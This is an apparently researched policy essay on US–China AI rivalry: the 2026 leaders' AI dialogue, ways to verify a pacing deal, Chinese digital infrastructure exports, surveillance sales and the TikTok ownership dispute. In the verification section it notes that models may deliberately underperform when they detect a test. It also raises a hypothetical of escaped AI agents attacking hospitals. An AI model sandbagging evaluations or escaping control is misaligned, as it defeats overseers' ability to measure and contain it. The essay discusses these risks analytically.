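Public plans are weak evidence of whether China has a secret superintelligence programme, since the government wouldn't announce one in a five-year plan. The way China allocates its chips is better evidence. Transformer found no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power, which a large state-led AGI project would need. Rendall and colleagues write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race haven't appeared. Chinese companies also still publish the weights of some of their best models, which Beijing would probably not allow if it expected those models to give it a decisive strategic advantage.

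The companies are more ambitious than the plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's AI business have all said they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. They also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

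Some of their staff feel caught in a race anyway. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to do this as well as he does within a year. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he wrote that if he stopped, other companies would build the same models and end his career just the same, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was describing a race between companies, not countries, but he also wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

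Official language has begun to change as well. A few days before Trump and Xi met in November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with people's and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, finds that it is getting harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor concern.

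China's targets and spending still suggest that its government mainly wants to use AI for economic purposes, though statements by officials and companies show signs of change. It isn't obvious that Americans should welcome this change, because if Xi came to believe in an intelligence explosion, he might want limits on the grounds that nobody could control it, or he might want China to get there first. China's armed forces would probably not argue for restraint. They have been writing about "intelligentised" warfare for more than a decade, and Lee sees little in their public doctrine to suggest they want to hold back.

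### Why Beijing called the slowdown fearmongering

Amodei's call for pacing appeared on Saturday 12 September. On Monday Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Chen Qingrui, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). State media called the proposal a Cold War playbook. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", though Stan notes that it was only a chief executive's personal blog post. Trump had rejected the idea the day before.

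Beijing objected to Amodei's terms but didn't deny that AI is dangerous. TC260 published its warnings about self-improving AI on the same Monday. Amodei wanted China to cooperate while the United States withheld chips and stayed ahead. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that this was asking for cooperation and containment at once. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance shouldn't become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages".

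These quotations come from the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper that chooses experts who support the official line, so they are weak evidence of the range of Chinese opinion. The complaint is still reasonable. If Amodei wanted chip controls purely to make time for safety, and somebody else in Washington wanted them purely to keep China weak, both would ask for the same controls, and Chinese officials could not tell which motive was behind them. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, gives a blunter explanation in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He says that China sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

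If the United States offered to relax its export controls in return for verified limits, China would find the offer harder to dismiss as Cold War thinking. But the United States would also be giving up what Amodei considers the main source of its lead.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two countries already had one modest agreement. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats this as a starting point for further cooperation. AI was on the agenda again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as the two dangers the leaders needed to discuss.

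Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump wrote beforehand that AI would be a big topic "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that this was China's position too. Both governments then published almost the same commitments. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same account but called the technology AI. The names differ because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains.

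If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might mistake the attack for an act of war, and a quick call over the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But the published text doesn't define an incident or oblige either side to report one. Neither government agreed to slow AI development, and Trump said after the summit he still meant to outpace China.

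The two leaders met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump told reporters they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", without saying which. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's short official record of the meeting is vaguer. Thorbecke reports that it calls for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". jacquesthibs finds that the record adds little detail to what Trump and Bessent said.

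Both governments have therefore put only talks and a communication channel in writing. The guardrails and the military promise rest on later statements by American officials. The two governments may also disagree about what "human control" means. Lee asks whose control Xi has in mind, and to the Party the phrase could mean that AI must obey the Party.

### Nobody wants to sign up for second place

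A columnist in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recalls reminding a Chinese counterpart that the Americans and Soviets needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) start from the same difficulty in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

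Whether a deal keeps China behind depends on what it limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American model scores 100 for ability and the best Chinese model 80. If the two governments agree that scores may rise by no more than 5 points a year, China stays 20 points behind for as long as the deal lasts. If they agree instead that no model may score above 120 until safety research catches up, and both sides gain 10 points a year, the Americans reach the ceiling in two years and the Chinese draw level with them in four.

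The ceiling would be much easier for Beijing to accept and much harder for Washington, because American officials who want the largest possible lead would be agreeing in advance to lose their lead in models, though not in compute. With several times as many chips, the United States could run more copies of an equally good model and move ahead again sooner if the deal collapsed. This arrangement seems the most promising basis for a compromise, but only if Americans care more about security than about having the best model, and if China doesn't see the compute gap as another way of keeping it in second place.

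### Using trade pressure to get a deal

Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Chips and the machines that make them are the obvious targets, since Washington already restricts both. Amodei also wants to restrict them, but mainly to keep the United States ahead. For the restrictions to work as a bargaining tool, the United States would have to be willing to lift them once China agreed.

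China therefore has to believe both that refusing will bring restrictions and that agreeing will end them. Suppose China values the outcomes like this:

| | United States restricts trade | United States doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| China refuses the deal | 2 | 6 |
| China accepts the deal | 1 | 5 |

The more Beijing doubts Washington's threat of restrictions, the more confidence it needs in Washington's promise before it accepts. If Beijing is certain that refusing will bring restrictions, refusing is worth 2, and accepting is worth more if the chance that Washington will keep its promise is above 25%. If Beijing sees only a 50% chance that Washington will carry out the threat, refusing is worth 4, and Beijing needs to be more than 75% sure that Washington will keep its promise.

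China now has reason to doubt both. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). A government that sells exemptions from its security rules may not carry out a threat that would also hurt itself. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption was already reshaping American chip policy and giving Beijing leverage. China can also retaliate, as it did when it restricted exports of critical minerals.

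Congress could make the threat more believable by writing a ban on advanced chips into law, as it is close to doing. But a ban that the president can't lift is useless in negotiations, so Congress would do better to let the president suspend it once inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to agreed limits.

In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe for themselves that climate change was real and serious, with a turning point in the late 2000s. He expects them to act on AI safety too if they see it as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand. If he is right, threats could backfire by making everyone in Beijing who favours limits seem to be speaking for Washington. But convincing Chinese policymakers might take much longer than Amodei thinks the world has. Trade pressure could work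 faster, though it becomes less effective as Chinese factories learn to make better chips.

Pressure also can't make China comply honestly. A government that signed only to escape restrictions would have a strong incentive to cheat, so the deal would depend even more on inspections.

### Checking whether the other side is cheating

Each country would gain if it secretly broke a limit that the other kept. Inspectors would have to catch a serious violation before the violator benefited from it, but they wouldn't have to catch every violation.

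Satellites and electricity use can reveal very large data centres without anybody's permission, and intelligence agencies already watch military and nuclear sites this way. How much they could reveal about AI depends on the size of the training run. Based on Epoch's estimates of the compute involved, training Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 145,000 Nvidia H200 chips and 200 megawatts, as much power as a small city uses. Training Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same six months later, would take roughly 1,700 chips and 2.4 megawatts over the same time, and a government could hide that in an ordinary industrial building. These figures assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

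Outsiders can fairly easily check compliance with a limit on enormous training runs, but the limit becomes less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less compute.

A server at a known place could also send a chip an encrypted message and use the delay before the reply to work out the chip's maximum distance. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, allowing for the return journey. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* recommends making such location checks compulsory for controlled chips. The checks would help against smuggling but wouldn't show what a chip is computing. They also wouldn't cover chips made in China unless Beijing agreed to add the same feature.

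Somebody has to get inside a data centre or trust its records to find out what it is doing. International inspectors have visited nuclear plants for decades, but no government has let a rival's inspectors into its leading AI data centres. The obstacle is that an inspector with enough access to check a training run might also be able to steal the model, and the same building may hold military work.

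In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check AI training that would reveal less. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and the developer would hand over a record of the training. Inspectors could then rerun small parts of it and check the results against the snapshots. No rival governments have tried this on each other, and both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips.

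Limits on what a model can do are even harder to check. A government could show inspectors a weaker model than its best. Even an honest government might not know what its models can do, because they may perform worse on purpose when they detect a test, as TC260 itself warns. Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, could help American companies trust one another, but China would have to trust evaluators it hadn't chosen.

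Waiting periods may be the hardest limits to verify, because if a company promises not to use a new model for AI research for 60 days and then breaks the promise, nothing visible from outside changes. Yet waiting periods and caps on research are among the measures that the AI Futures Project expects to gain the most time. The two governments could agree on giant data centres much sooner than on how companies use AI to improve AI, which is what Amodei fears most.

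The two governments don't need inspections to warn each other about an escaped AI system. They could start with the incident channel if they agree on what to report.

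## How networks, data centres and loans turn into influence

Marc Andreessen named 5G networks and Belt and Road loans among the means by which China would spread its methods of control. For him to be right, foreign governments that buy Chinese equipment have to become so dependent on the supplier that switching to another would mean high costs or long delays, and China has to use that dependence to change what those governments or their people do or believe. Chinese companies have made the sales, but it is much harder to show that the sales have given Beijing influence.

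### What China builds abroad

China finances and builds railways, ports and power stations in other countries through the Belt and Road Initiative, which began in 2013. It added the Digital Silk Road in 2015. Under it, Chinese companies lay fibre and undersea cables, build mobile networks and data centres, and install "safe city" systems, which link street cameras to police control rooms. Huawei and ZTE build the mobile networks, Alibaba and Tencent run cloud services, and Hikvision sells cameras. By 2021 Huawei had built half of Africa's 3G networks and around 70% of its 4G networks, according to *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026).

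Beijing doesn't run all this as a single programme. *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025) calls it "state enabled". Ministries set broad priorities, state banks finance some projects and diplomats help with deals, but companies mostly decide where to sell. Some companies use the Digital Silk Road label opportunistically. Thibaut writes that Tencent and Alibaba applied it to existing investments in Southeast Asia to win political support. The label became a liability abroad once Washington started campaigning against Huawei, so a deal without it may still have had state help.

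China is strongest in mobile networks and surveillance equipment. But American and allied companies built over 90% of the world's undersea cable infrastructure, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon, and American companies have 70% of the world's cloud market.

### Where the money comes from

In *Chasing China*, Parks, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count $2.2 trillion of loans and grants from Chinese state institutions to the rest of the world between 2000 and 2023. Beijing doesn't publish these deals, so the researchers' lab, AidData, pieces them together from contracts, company accounts and official records.

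Digital projects are a small part of Chinese development finance. Thibaut cites an AidData estimate that China had committed or provided over $74 billion for them by 2021. AidData's total for Chinese development finance from 2000 to 2021 was about $1.5 trillion, so the digital share was roughly 5%, though the two figures may be based on different definitions. Other counts differ widely. ORF's *The Digital Silk Road and Smart City Networks in the Indo-Pacific* (2025) estimates that Chinese state and private companies invested, lent or contracted just over $22 billion under the Digital Silk Road from 2017 to 2023.

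Most digital sales don't involve a state loan. Chilukuri and Scanlon cite an estimate that only about 10% of Digital Silk Road projects between 2015 and 2022 received direct state-backed loans. A large African phone company can buy Huawei equipment with its own money. The loans matter most when the buyer is a government that can't pay for the equipment itself.

The Export-Import Bank of China offered Ghana a $200 million buyer's credit for a safe city system with 8,400 cameras, two data centres and software to analyse the video. With a buyer's credit, the bank lends to the customer, who pays the supplier straight away and repays the bank over the following years. The Export-Import Bank typically requires the borrower to spend at least half of the money on goods from Chinese suppliers, so the loan also brings them export orders. Sometimes the supplier is the lender. ZTE and Huawei lent Ethiopia's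 government about $3.5 billion, probably with money from the China Development Bank, for telecoms projects that the two companies then carried out.

*Beyond Belt and Road* (Kenny 2026), a Center for Global Development note, puts the average interest rate on China's loans to governments at nearly double the World Bank's 2.1%. But the equipment is often cheap. Chinese subsidies have at times let Huawei and ZTE bid at least 30% below Western competitors. For example, a Chinese network might cost $200 million and its Western equivalent $286 million. If a government repaid either loan in equal instalments over 15 years, it would pay about $18 million a year for the Chinese network at 4% interest. It would pay about $22 million a year for the Western one, even at the World Bank's lower rate.

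Loan terms that protect the lender could later give it power over the borrower. Many contracts require the borrower to pay money into an escrow account, which the lender can take if an instalment is late. Kenny also reports broad terms for cancelling loans, and clauses that forbid the borrower to reveal what it has signed. This secrecy makes it hard for other creditors and the country's voters to know how much the country owes. In one case from AidData's *Chasing China*, the Karachi branch of a Chinese state bank lent Pakistan's central bank $1.3 billion, and Pakistan's government recorded the loan as domestic debt.

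China now lends governments much less than it used to. Kenny reports that new loan commitments to governments came to about $7 billion in 2023, a quarter of the 2010s level, and that in 2024 governments paid China $34 billion more than they received from it. Parks and colleagues call the collapse of Chinese lending a myth, having found $141 billion of new Chinese loans and grants in 2023, but their total includes loans to companies, to rich countries and to borrowers that need cash to get through a crisis. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries received 88% of Chinese lending in 2000 and 24% in 2023. Andreessen warned about Belt and Road loans in 2023, when the kind he seems to have had in mind was already in decline.

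### From hardware to rules

NSDPI's *Digital Infrastructure as a PRC Strategic Resource* (August 2026), a University of Virginia white paper, describes four stages by which a sale can lead to lasting dependence. First, a Chinese company supplies hardware that a country urgently needs. It then adds software and AI platforms that officials use every day. Next, the government adapts its regulations in ways that favor the systems it already has. Finally, the company uses the project as a template for other countries.

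Ecuador's emergency and surveillance network, ECU-911, fits the first two stages well. Chinese contractors built the whole system with loans from Chinese state banks. It has 16 regional command centres and over 4,000 cameras, and AI software analyses the video and sends evidence to prosecutors. The cameras are easy to replace, but replacing the software would mean moving years of records, retraining operators and reconnecting the police, ambulances and courts, all without interrupting the emergency service. Thibaut describes the same process more generally, with each layer making it more convenient to buy the next from the same supplier.

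The third stage is less certain. A government with a Chinese platform has a practical reason to require new equipment to be compatible with it, which could exclude competitors even if no one in Beijing asked for that. This would favor the supplier, but it isn't the same as adopting Chinese rules on privacy or censorship. As for the fourth stage, Chinese companies have sold similar systems to other countries, including Bolivia and Venezuela. Successful suppliers everywhere use existing customers to attract new ones, so these sales are weak evidence of the "coordinated strategy" that NSDPI describes.

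Ecuador's later history is a better test of whether dependence produced influence. President Rafael Correa's government borrowed more than $10 billion from China in 21 loans, and Correa spoke gratefully of China's help. His successor, Lenín Moreno, moved towards Washington. In January 2021 the American government's development bank agreed in outline to help Ecuador refinance Chinese debt with around $3 billion, in return for Ecuador keeping Chinese suppliers out of its telecoms networks. Ecuador still had the cameras and the debts, but they hadn't kept its government on China's side.

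### Data and the threat to cut off service

A supplier that runs a country's networks may be able to read what passes through them. In 2018, reports emerged that the African Union's headquarters, which Chinese companies had built and equipped, had been sending data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. Beijing denied it. Chilukuri and Scanlon also mention a government data centre that Huawei built in Papua New Guinea, which had serious weaknesses that seemed deliberate.

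Stolen data can help China negotiate, because its diplomats would know what the other side would accept. China could also use the data for blackmail. But spying alone doesn't change what a government does, and it can backfire. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the United States had been spying on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. She called off a state visit to Washington, and Brazil backed a new cable to Portugal so that less of its traffic would pass through the United States.

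The threat to withhold service is potentially much stronger. A mobile network can run for a while without its supplier, but it eventually needs spare parts and software updates, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer almost at once. A Chinese company could stop maintaining a port's computers during a dispute over Taiwan. There is no well-known case of China switching off a customer's network to win a political concession. Doing so would frighten every other customer and put foreign sales at risk, which brought Huawei nearly $50 billion in 2024, 41% of its revenue. The threat is therefore hard to believe in an ordinary disagreement, such as one over a UN vote, but it might be more credible during a war, when lost sales would matter less.

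### Votes on internet standards

Standards are technical rules that let equipment from different companies work together. A country whose companies write them can gain sales and royalties, and some standards also affect how easily a government can control a network.

In 2019 and 2020 Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed work on "New IP", a new set of basic rules for the internet, at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency where only governments vote. Critics feared that it would make central control of the internet easier. In July 2020 ten African governments formally supported the proposal. *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance* (Tugendhat and Voo, 2021) tests whether the supporters were the governments that had borrowed from China for technology projects. It compiles 90 such loans from 2000 to 2019 and finds very little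 connection between borrowing and support. Eight of the ten supporters had borrowed, but most borrowers did not support the proposal, and Ethiopia, by far the largest borrower, took no public position.

This result is less clear than it sounds. The charts show just over 30 borrowing countries, so about a quarter of the borrowers supported New IP, compared with around one in ten of the other African countries. With only ten signatures, the difference could easily be due to chance. Governments friendly to China may also be more likely both to borrow from it and to support its proposals. Ethiopia borrowed $3.5 billion and did not sign, which suggests that loans don't reliably win votes on standards.

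Tugendhat and Voo also found that China's average lending for technology in Africa fell after the Digital Silk Road began, from roughly $600 million a year in 2000 to 2014 to $435 million a year in 2015 to 2018.

### UN votes and public opinion

Studies of Chinese finance in general find more signs of influence. Damian Raess, Wanlin Ren and Patrick Wagner compared how much countries received in Chinese state loans on roughly commercial terms with how they voted in the UN General Assembly. As Thibaut recounts, countries that received more voted more like China, and the link was especially clear among democracies. One explanation is that voters credit elected leaders for a new dam or port, which gives those leaders a reason to stay on good terms with whoever paid for it.

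But countries may also borrow from China because they already agree with it. A 2025 study of Latin America found that left-wing governments, and those that already voted differently from the United States at the UN, were more likely to take Chinese loans. Comparing votes with loans therefore can't by itself show how many votes the loans changed. Many General Assembly resolutions have no practical effect, so governments lose little by voting with a lender.

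Another 2025 study found that China's development projects raised public approval of the Chinese government by more than 2.2 percentage points a year on average in the places it examined. Large, well-publicised projects had the largest effect. The gains were concentrated in African countries, in countries that switch sides at the UN, and in places where people already thought well of China.

The projects influenced what people believed, but the effect is modest and a government may ignore it. Much of the finance behind both results went to roads and dams. A bridge is more visible than a data centre, so digital projects may win less goodwill for the same money.

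### Facial recognition and repression

The best evidence that Chinese technology helps authoritarian governments comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. Their database covers 1,636 facial recognition deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China exported much more of this technology than other countries, and its lead was larger than in other advanced technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China. In a 2023 version of the study, Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technologies from China.

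They also found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home, and that these purchases coincided with a wider decline in the quality of their institutions.

This doesn't show that the cameras caused the decline. A ruler who has just faced mass protests may arrest opponents, weaken the courts and buy cameras all at once, and might have done the first two without China's help. So Beraja and colleagues say only that China "may be" exporting its surveillance state. The timing does suggest that the buyers wanted these systems for political control and weren't just tricked into buying them.

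Such sales can do a lot of harm without giving China any influence. In Venezuela, ZTE helped Nicolás Maduro's government build a system that tracked people's welfare benefits, social media use and voting history. Beijing didn't have to persuade Maduro to want the system. American leadership in AI models might not prevent similar sales either, because facial recognition doesn't need a frontier model. Western governments could do more by helping local courts and legislators limit how the police use cameras, whoever makes them. Chilukuri and Scanlon, who want the United States to counter the Digital Silk Road, accept that the technology's political effect depends on how a country governs it.

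### The debt-trap dispute

In 2017 the Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney popularised the claim that China practises "debt-trap diplomacy", deliberately lending countries more than they can repay and then taking over strategic assets or demanding political favours when they get into trouble.

The usual example is Hambantota, a Sri Lankan port built partly with Chinese loans. It lost money, and in 2017 Sri Lanka leased it to a Chinese company for 99 years in return for $1.1 billion. Deborah Brautigam and Meg Rithmire, two American scholars of Chinese investment, argue that this wasn't a seizure. Sri Lanka owed more to international bondholders than to China, and it used the money to strengthen its foreign currency reserves. The lease also didn't cancel the port loans, as it would have if the lender had been taking the port in place of repayment.

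They are convincing about Hambantota, but the lending can do harm even without a deliberate trap. Kenny writes that its scale and cost, together with China's reluctance to reschedule or write off loans, contributed to the recent debt crises. By 2018 developing countries owed China more than $350 billion, more than they owed the World Bank. A government that will soon need Beijing to postpone a payment has an obvious reason not to offend it. Parks and colleagues go further and say that China aims to become a lender that no one can risk antagonising. Such a lender would have power over its borrowers even if nobody had planned their difficulties.

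Digital projects fit the debt-trap story particularly badly. A port keeps much of its value when it changes hands, but a foreign lender would gain little by repossessing ageing 4G masts or another country's police cameras. The digital share of the debt is also small, so if China gains leverage over a country that can't pay, most of that leverage will come from loans for railways, power stations and general budgets, which have nothing to do with AI.

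### What buyers want

Buyers cite ordinary reasons for choosing Chinese technology, such as price and convenience. In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud services commonly cost 20% to 40% less than American ones, according to Thibaut. Chinese companies also offer equipment, software, maintenance and sometimes a loan in one contract. A business owner in Jakarta told Chilukuri and Scanlon that this lets local partners "press the easy button". Buying an equivalent American package could mean dealing with several companies and government agencies, each with its own rules.

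Some governments worry less about Chinese spying than Washington would like. One official response in Chilukuri and Scanlon's interviews was "We don't care about being listened to by the Chinese." After Snowden's leaks, many governments assumed that somebody would be listening anyway, and saw American warnings about Huawei as an attempt to protect America's own access.

Corruption may explain some purchases. A prominent Kenyan lawyer alleged that Chinese companies routinely paid kickbacks of 10% to 30% of a contract's value. Some buyers also end up with more than they need. Brazilian industry experts said that several towns had committed themselves to running costs they couldn't sustain, and that suppliers had responded by offering extra services at the same basic price. Such a town may well depend on a company that wants its money, but that isn't evidence that Beijing controls the town's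 policies.

Governments can also renegotiate or cancel foreign-backed projects. Malaysia suspended a Chinese-built railway in 2018 after a change of government, and the next year it negotiated the price down by about a third, from 65.5 billion ringgit to 44 billion. Sierra Leone cancelled a Chinese-financed airport in 2018.

Solomon Islands has accepted funding for its networks from both Australia and China. It had chosen Huawei to lay an undersea cable to Australia, but in 2018 it accepted a cable that Australia mostly paid for. In 2019 it switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China, the kind of major political change that people worried about Chinese influence have in mind. In 2022 it borrowed $66 million from China for Huawei to build mobile phone towers. The loan came after the switch, so dependence on Huawei's network can't have caused it, but the prospect of Chinese money more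 generally may have.

These examples don't prove that every buyer can leave. Malaysia is much richer than most borrowers, and Solomon Islands had a neighbour willing to pay for an alternative. A poor country with no other offer is in a weaker position. Help is most useful before it signs, while it can still compare prices and require that its data be easy to move to another system.

### The American offer

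The United States is trying to sell its own technology stack. Trump's July 2025 order creating the American AI Exports Program asked groups of companies to propose complete packages, which federal agencies would help finance and promote. In December 2025 the State Department added Pax Silica, an agreement with partners such as Japan and South Korea to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Pax Silica resembles a club of suppliers more than an aid programme, and several of its members were already close American allies. If a member gave up a Chinese supplier it would otherwise have kept, that would be evidence of influence.

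The United States has put far less public money into its effort. Chilukuri and Scanlon put export credit in 2022 at $39 billion for China and $2.7 billion for the United States. They want Congress to quadruple the lending limit of America's development bank, to $240 billion. The Atlantic Council's *Financing the Future of Connectivity* (2026) recommends blended finance, in which public lenders take on some of the risk to attract private investors. It says that building digital infrastructure abroad "is not an act of charity" and that the aim is to shape who governs the internet.

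A customer of an American cloud company can be as dependent as a customer of Huawei. Snowden showed that American agencies had used their country's position in global networks to collect data. Washington has also withheld technology through export controls, so foreign governments have more reason to take an American threat seriously than a Chinese one. Chilukuri and Scanlon warn that the United States can't ask countries to avoid dependence on China while using tariffs and export controls to pressure them.

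The United States used access to its technology to change the behaviour of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the ruling family. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. Under American pressure it agreed to remove the equipment, and its investment arm sold its Chinese shares. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. G42 complied because it needed advanced American chips and couldn't get anything comparable elsewhere. By contrast, a country that buys Chinese cameras or mobile networks can usually find another supplier, if it can afford one.

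Even this influence was narrow. The United Arab Emirates changed what one company bought, but the country had joined the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, that January and kept trading heavily with China. American leverage could also weaken. In July 2025, reports emerged that Huawei was trying to sell its own AI chips in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia. Those chips were well behind the best American ones, but they may be good enough for a ministry that mainly wants to run a chatbot or translate documents.

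## How consumer apps and downloadable models turn into influence

Andreessen also named apps such as TikTok as a way for China to spread its methods of control. Unlike a mobile network, an app needs no government contract, because people install it themselves. Companies now adopt Chinese open-weight models in much the same way, by downloading them and building them into their own products.

Beijing could use such products to collect user data, to change what an app shows people, or to spread its own limits on speech through a model's answers. Collecting data requires only a copy of the company's records, though spying alone isn't influence. Changing a feed requires help from whoever controls the app's software. Limits on speech that developers train into a model are copied along with it, without further action by Beijing, but Beijing can't adjust them in copies that people have already downloaded.

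### What TikTok collects

According to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), TikTok had more than 170 million users in the United States and over a billion worldwide. The app reportedly collects their precise location, phone contacts, private messages and typing rhythm. If a user shares a contact list, TikTok can read names, job titles and notes about people who never installed the app. American officials feared that China would use this data to track federal employees, find material for blackmail and spy on companies.

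Chinese law requires ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to assist with intelligence work and give the authorities access to private data it holds. Officials would only have to ask, and outsiders might never learn of the request.

ByteDance staff in China have seen American users' data. In July 2024 the Justice Department told an appeals court that TikTok employees had used an internal system called Lark to send sensitive information about American users (Fortune, 2024). In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that some of its employees had looked up journalists' data to find out who was leaking to them. Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers of European users' data to China. But none of these cases shows that the Chinese government obtained the data.

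### The law and the ruling

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business. The law also barred the new owners from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm or agreeing to share data with it.

The government defended the TikTok law as a way to keep Americans' data from China and to stop China from secretly altering what Americans see. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, relying only on the data argument. TikTok had argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The Court replied that Congress could act on a reasonable prediction even if China hadn't yet used its power to demand the data. It concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data alone, so it didn't decide whether the fear of manipulation could justify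 the law. The ruling is therefore not evidence that TikTok manipulated content. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the Court's decision not to rely on the manipulation argument, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion".

Trump took office three days later and repeatedly put off enforcement. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) objects that the Justice Department's reasoning would let a president nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they were inconvenient.

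### Who runs American TikTok now

In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American app into a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together own 45%. ByteDance is the largest single shareholder, with 19.9%, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). Most of the directors are American. The joint venture handles data security and content moderation, while TikTok's existing American companies keep advertising and online shopping.

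The joint venture promised to store American data in Oracle's cloud and retrain the recommendation algorithm on it, according to Silver Lake's announcement. Retraining replaces what the system has learned about which videos hold people's attention. But if an engineer had written a separate rule to demote videos about Tibet, retraining wouldn't remove it, so somebody also has to inspect the code. ByteDance still owns the intellectual property in the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, according to Legis1.

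A continuing licence is hard to reconcile with a law that forbids cooperation on the algorithm, but Congress left that judgement to the president, and Trump approved the deal. Gordon (2026) observes in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the deal looks a lot like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier. The Biden administration negotiated with ByteDance over safeguards in 2021 and 2022 and decided that the company's offer was inadequate.

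The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that ByteDance no longer owned the American app for the Act's purposes, so federal employees could install it on their work phones. The office took the key facts from a letter by the joint venture's own general counsel. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) then withdrew the government's instructions for keeping TikTok off official devices.

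Four months after the TikTok deal, Senator Ed Markey (2026) complained that the joint venture had disclosed too little about its safeguards against Chinese manipulation for the public to judge them. Investors in TikTok's competitors go further in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), alleging that ByteDance can still take Americans' data and force propaganda on them. These investors have money at stake, and no court has confirmed their allegations.

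Mike Masnick of Techdirt, by contrast, suspects that the original alarm about TikTok was baseless, because users never had to switch to a new app. Politicians may also have stopped worrying because the new owners included Trump's friends, which has no bearing on whether the danger was real. The deal covers only the United States, and more than 80% of TikTok's users live elsewhere.

### Has Beijing changed what users see?

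China's government has some legal influence over TikTok's algorithm. In 2020 it added recommendation technology to the list of exports that need its permission, which gave it a say in any sale. Legis1 reports that a firm backed by China's internet regulator also has a 1% stake and a board seat in a ByteDance company that holds licences for some of its core technology in China. That gives officials a say in ByteDance's Chinese business, though not necessarily in TikTok.

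TikTok once enforced Chinese limits on speech abroad. In 2019 the Guardian published leaked guidelines that required TikTok's moderators to suppress videos about the Tiananmen Square massacre, Tibetan independence and the banned religious group Falun Gong. TikTok replied that it had already dropped those rules. Managers may have written them to avoid trouble with Beijing, without being ordered to.

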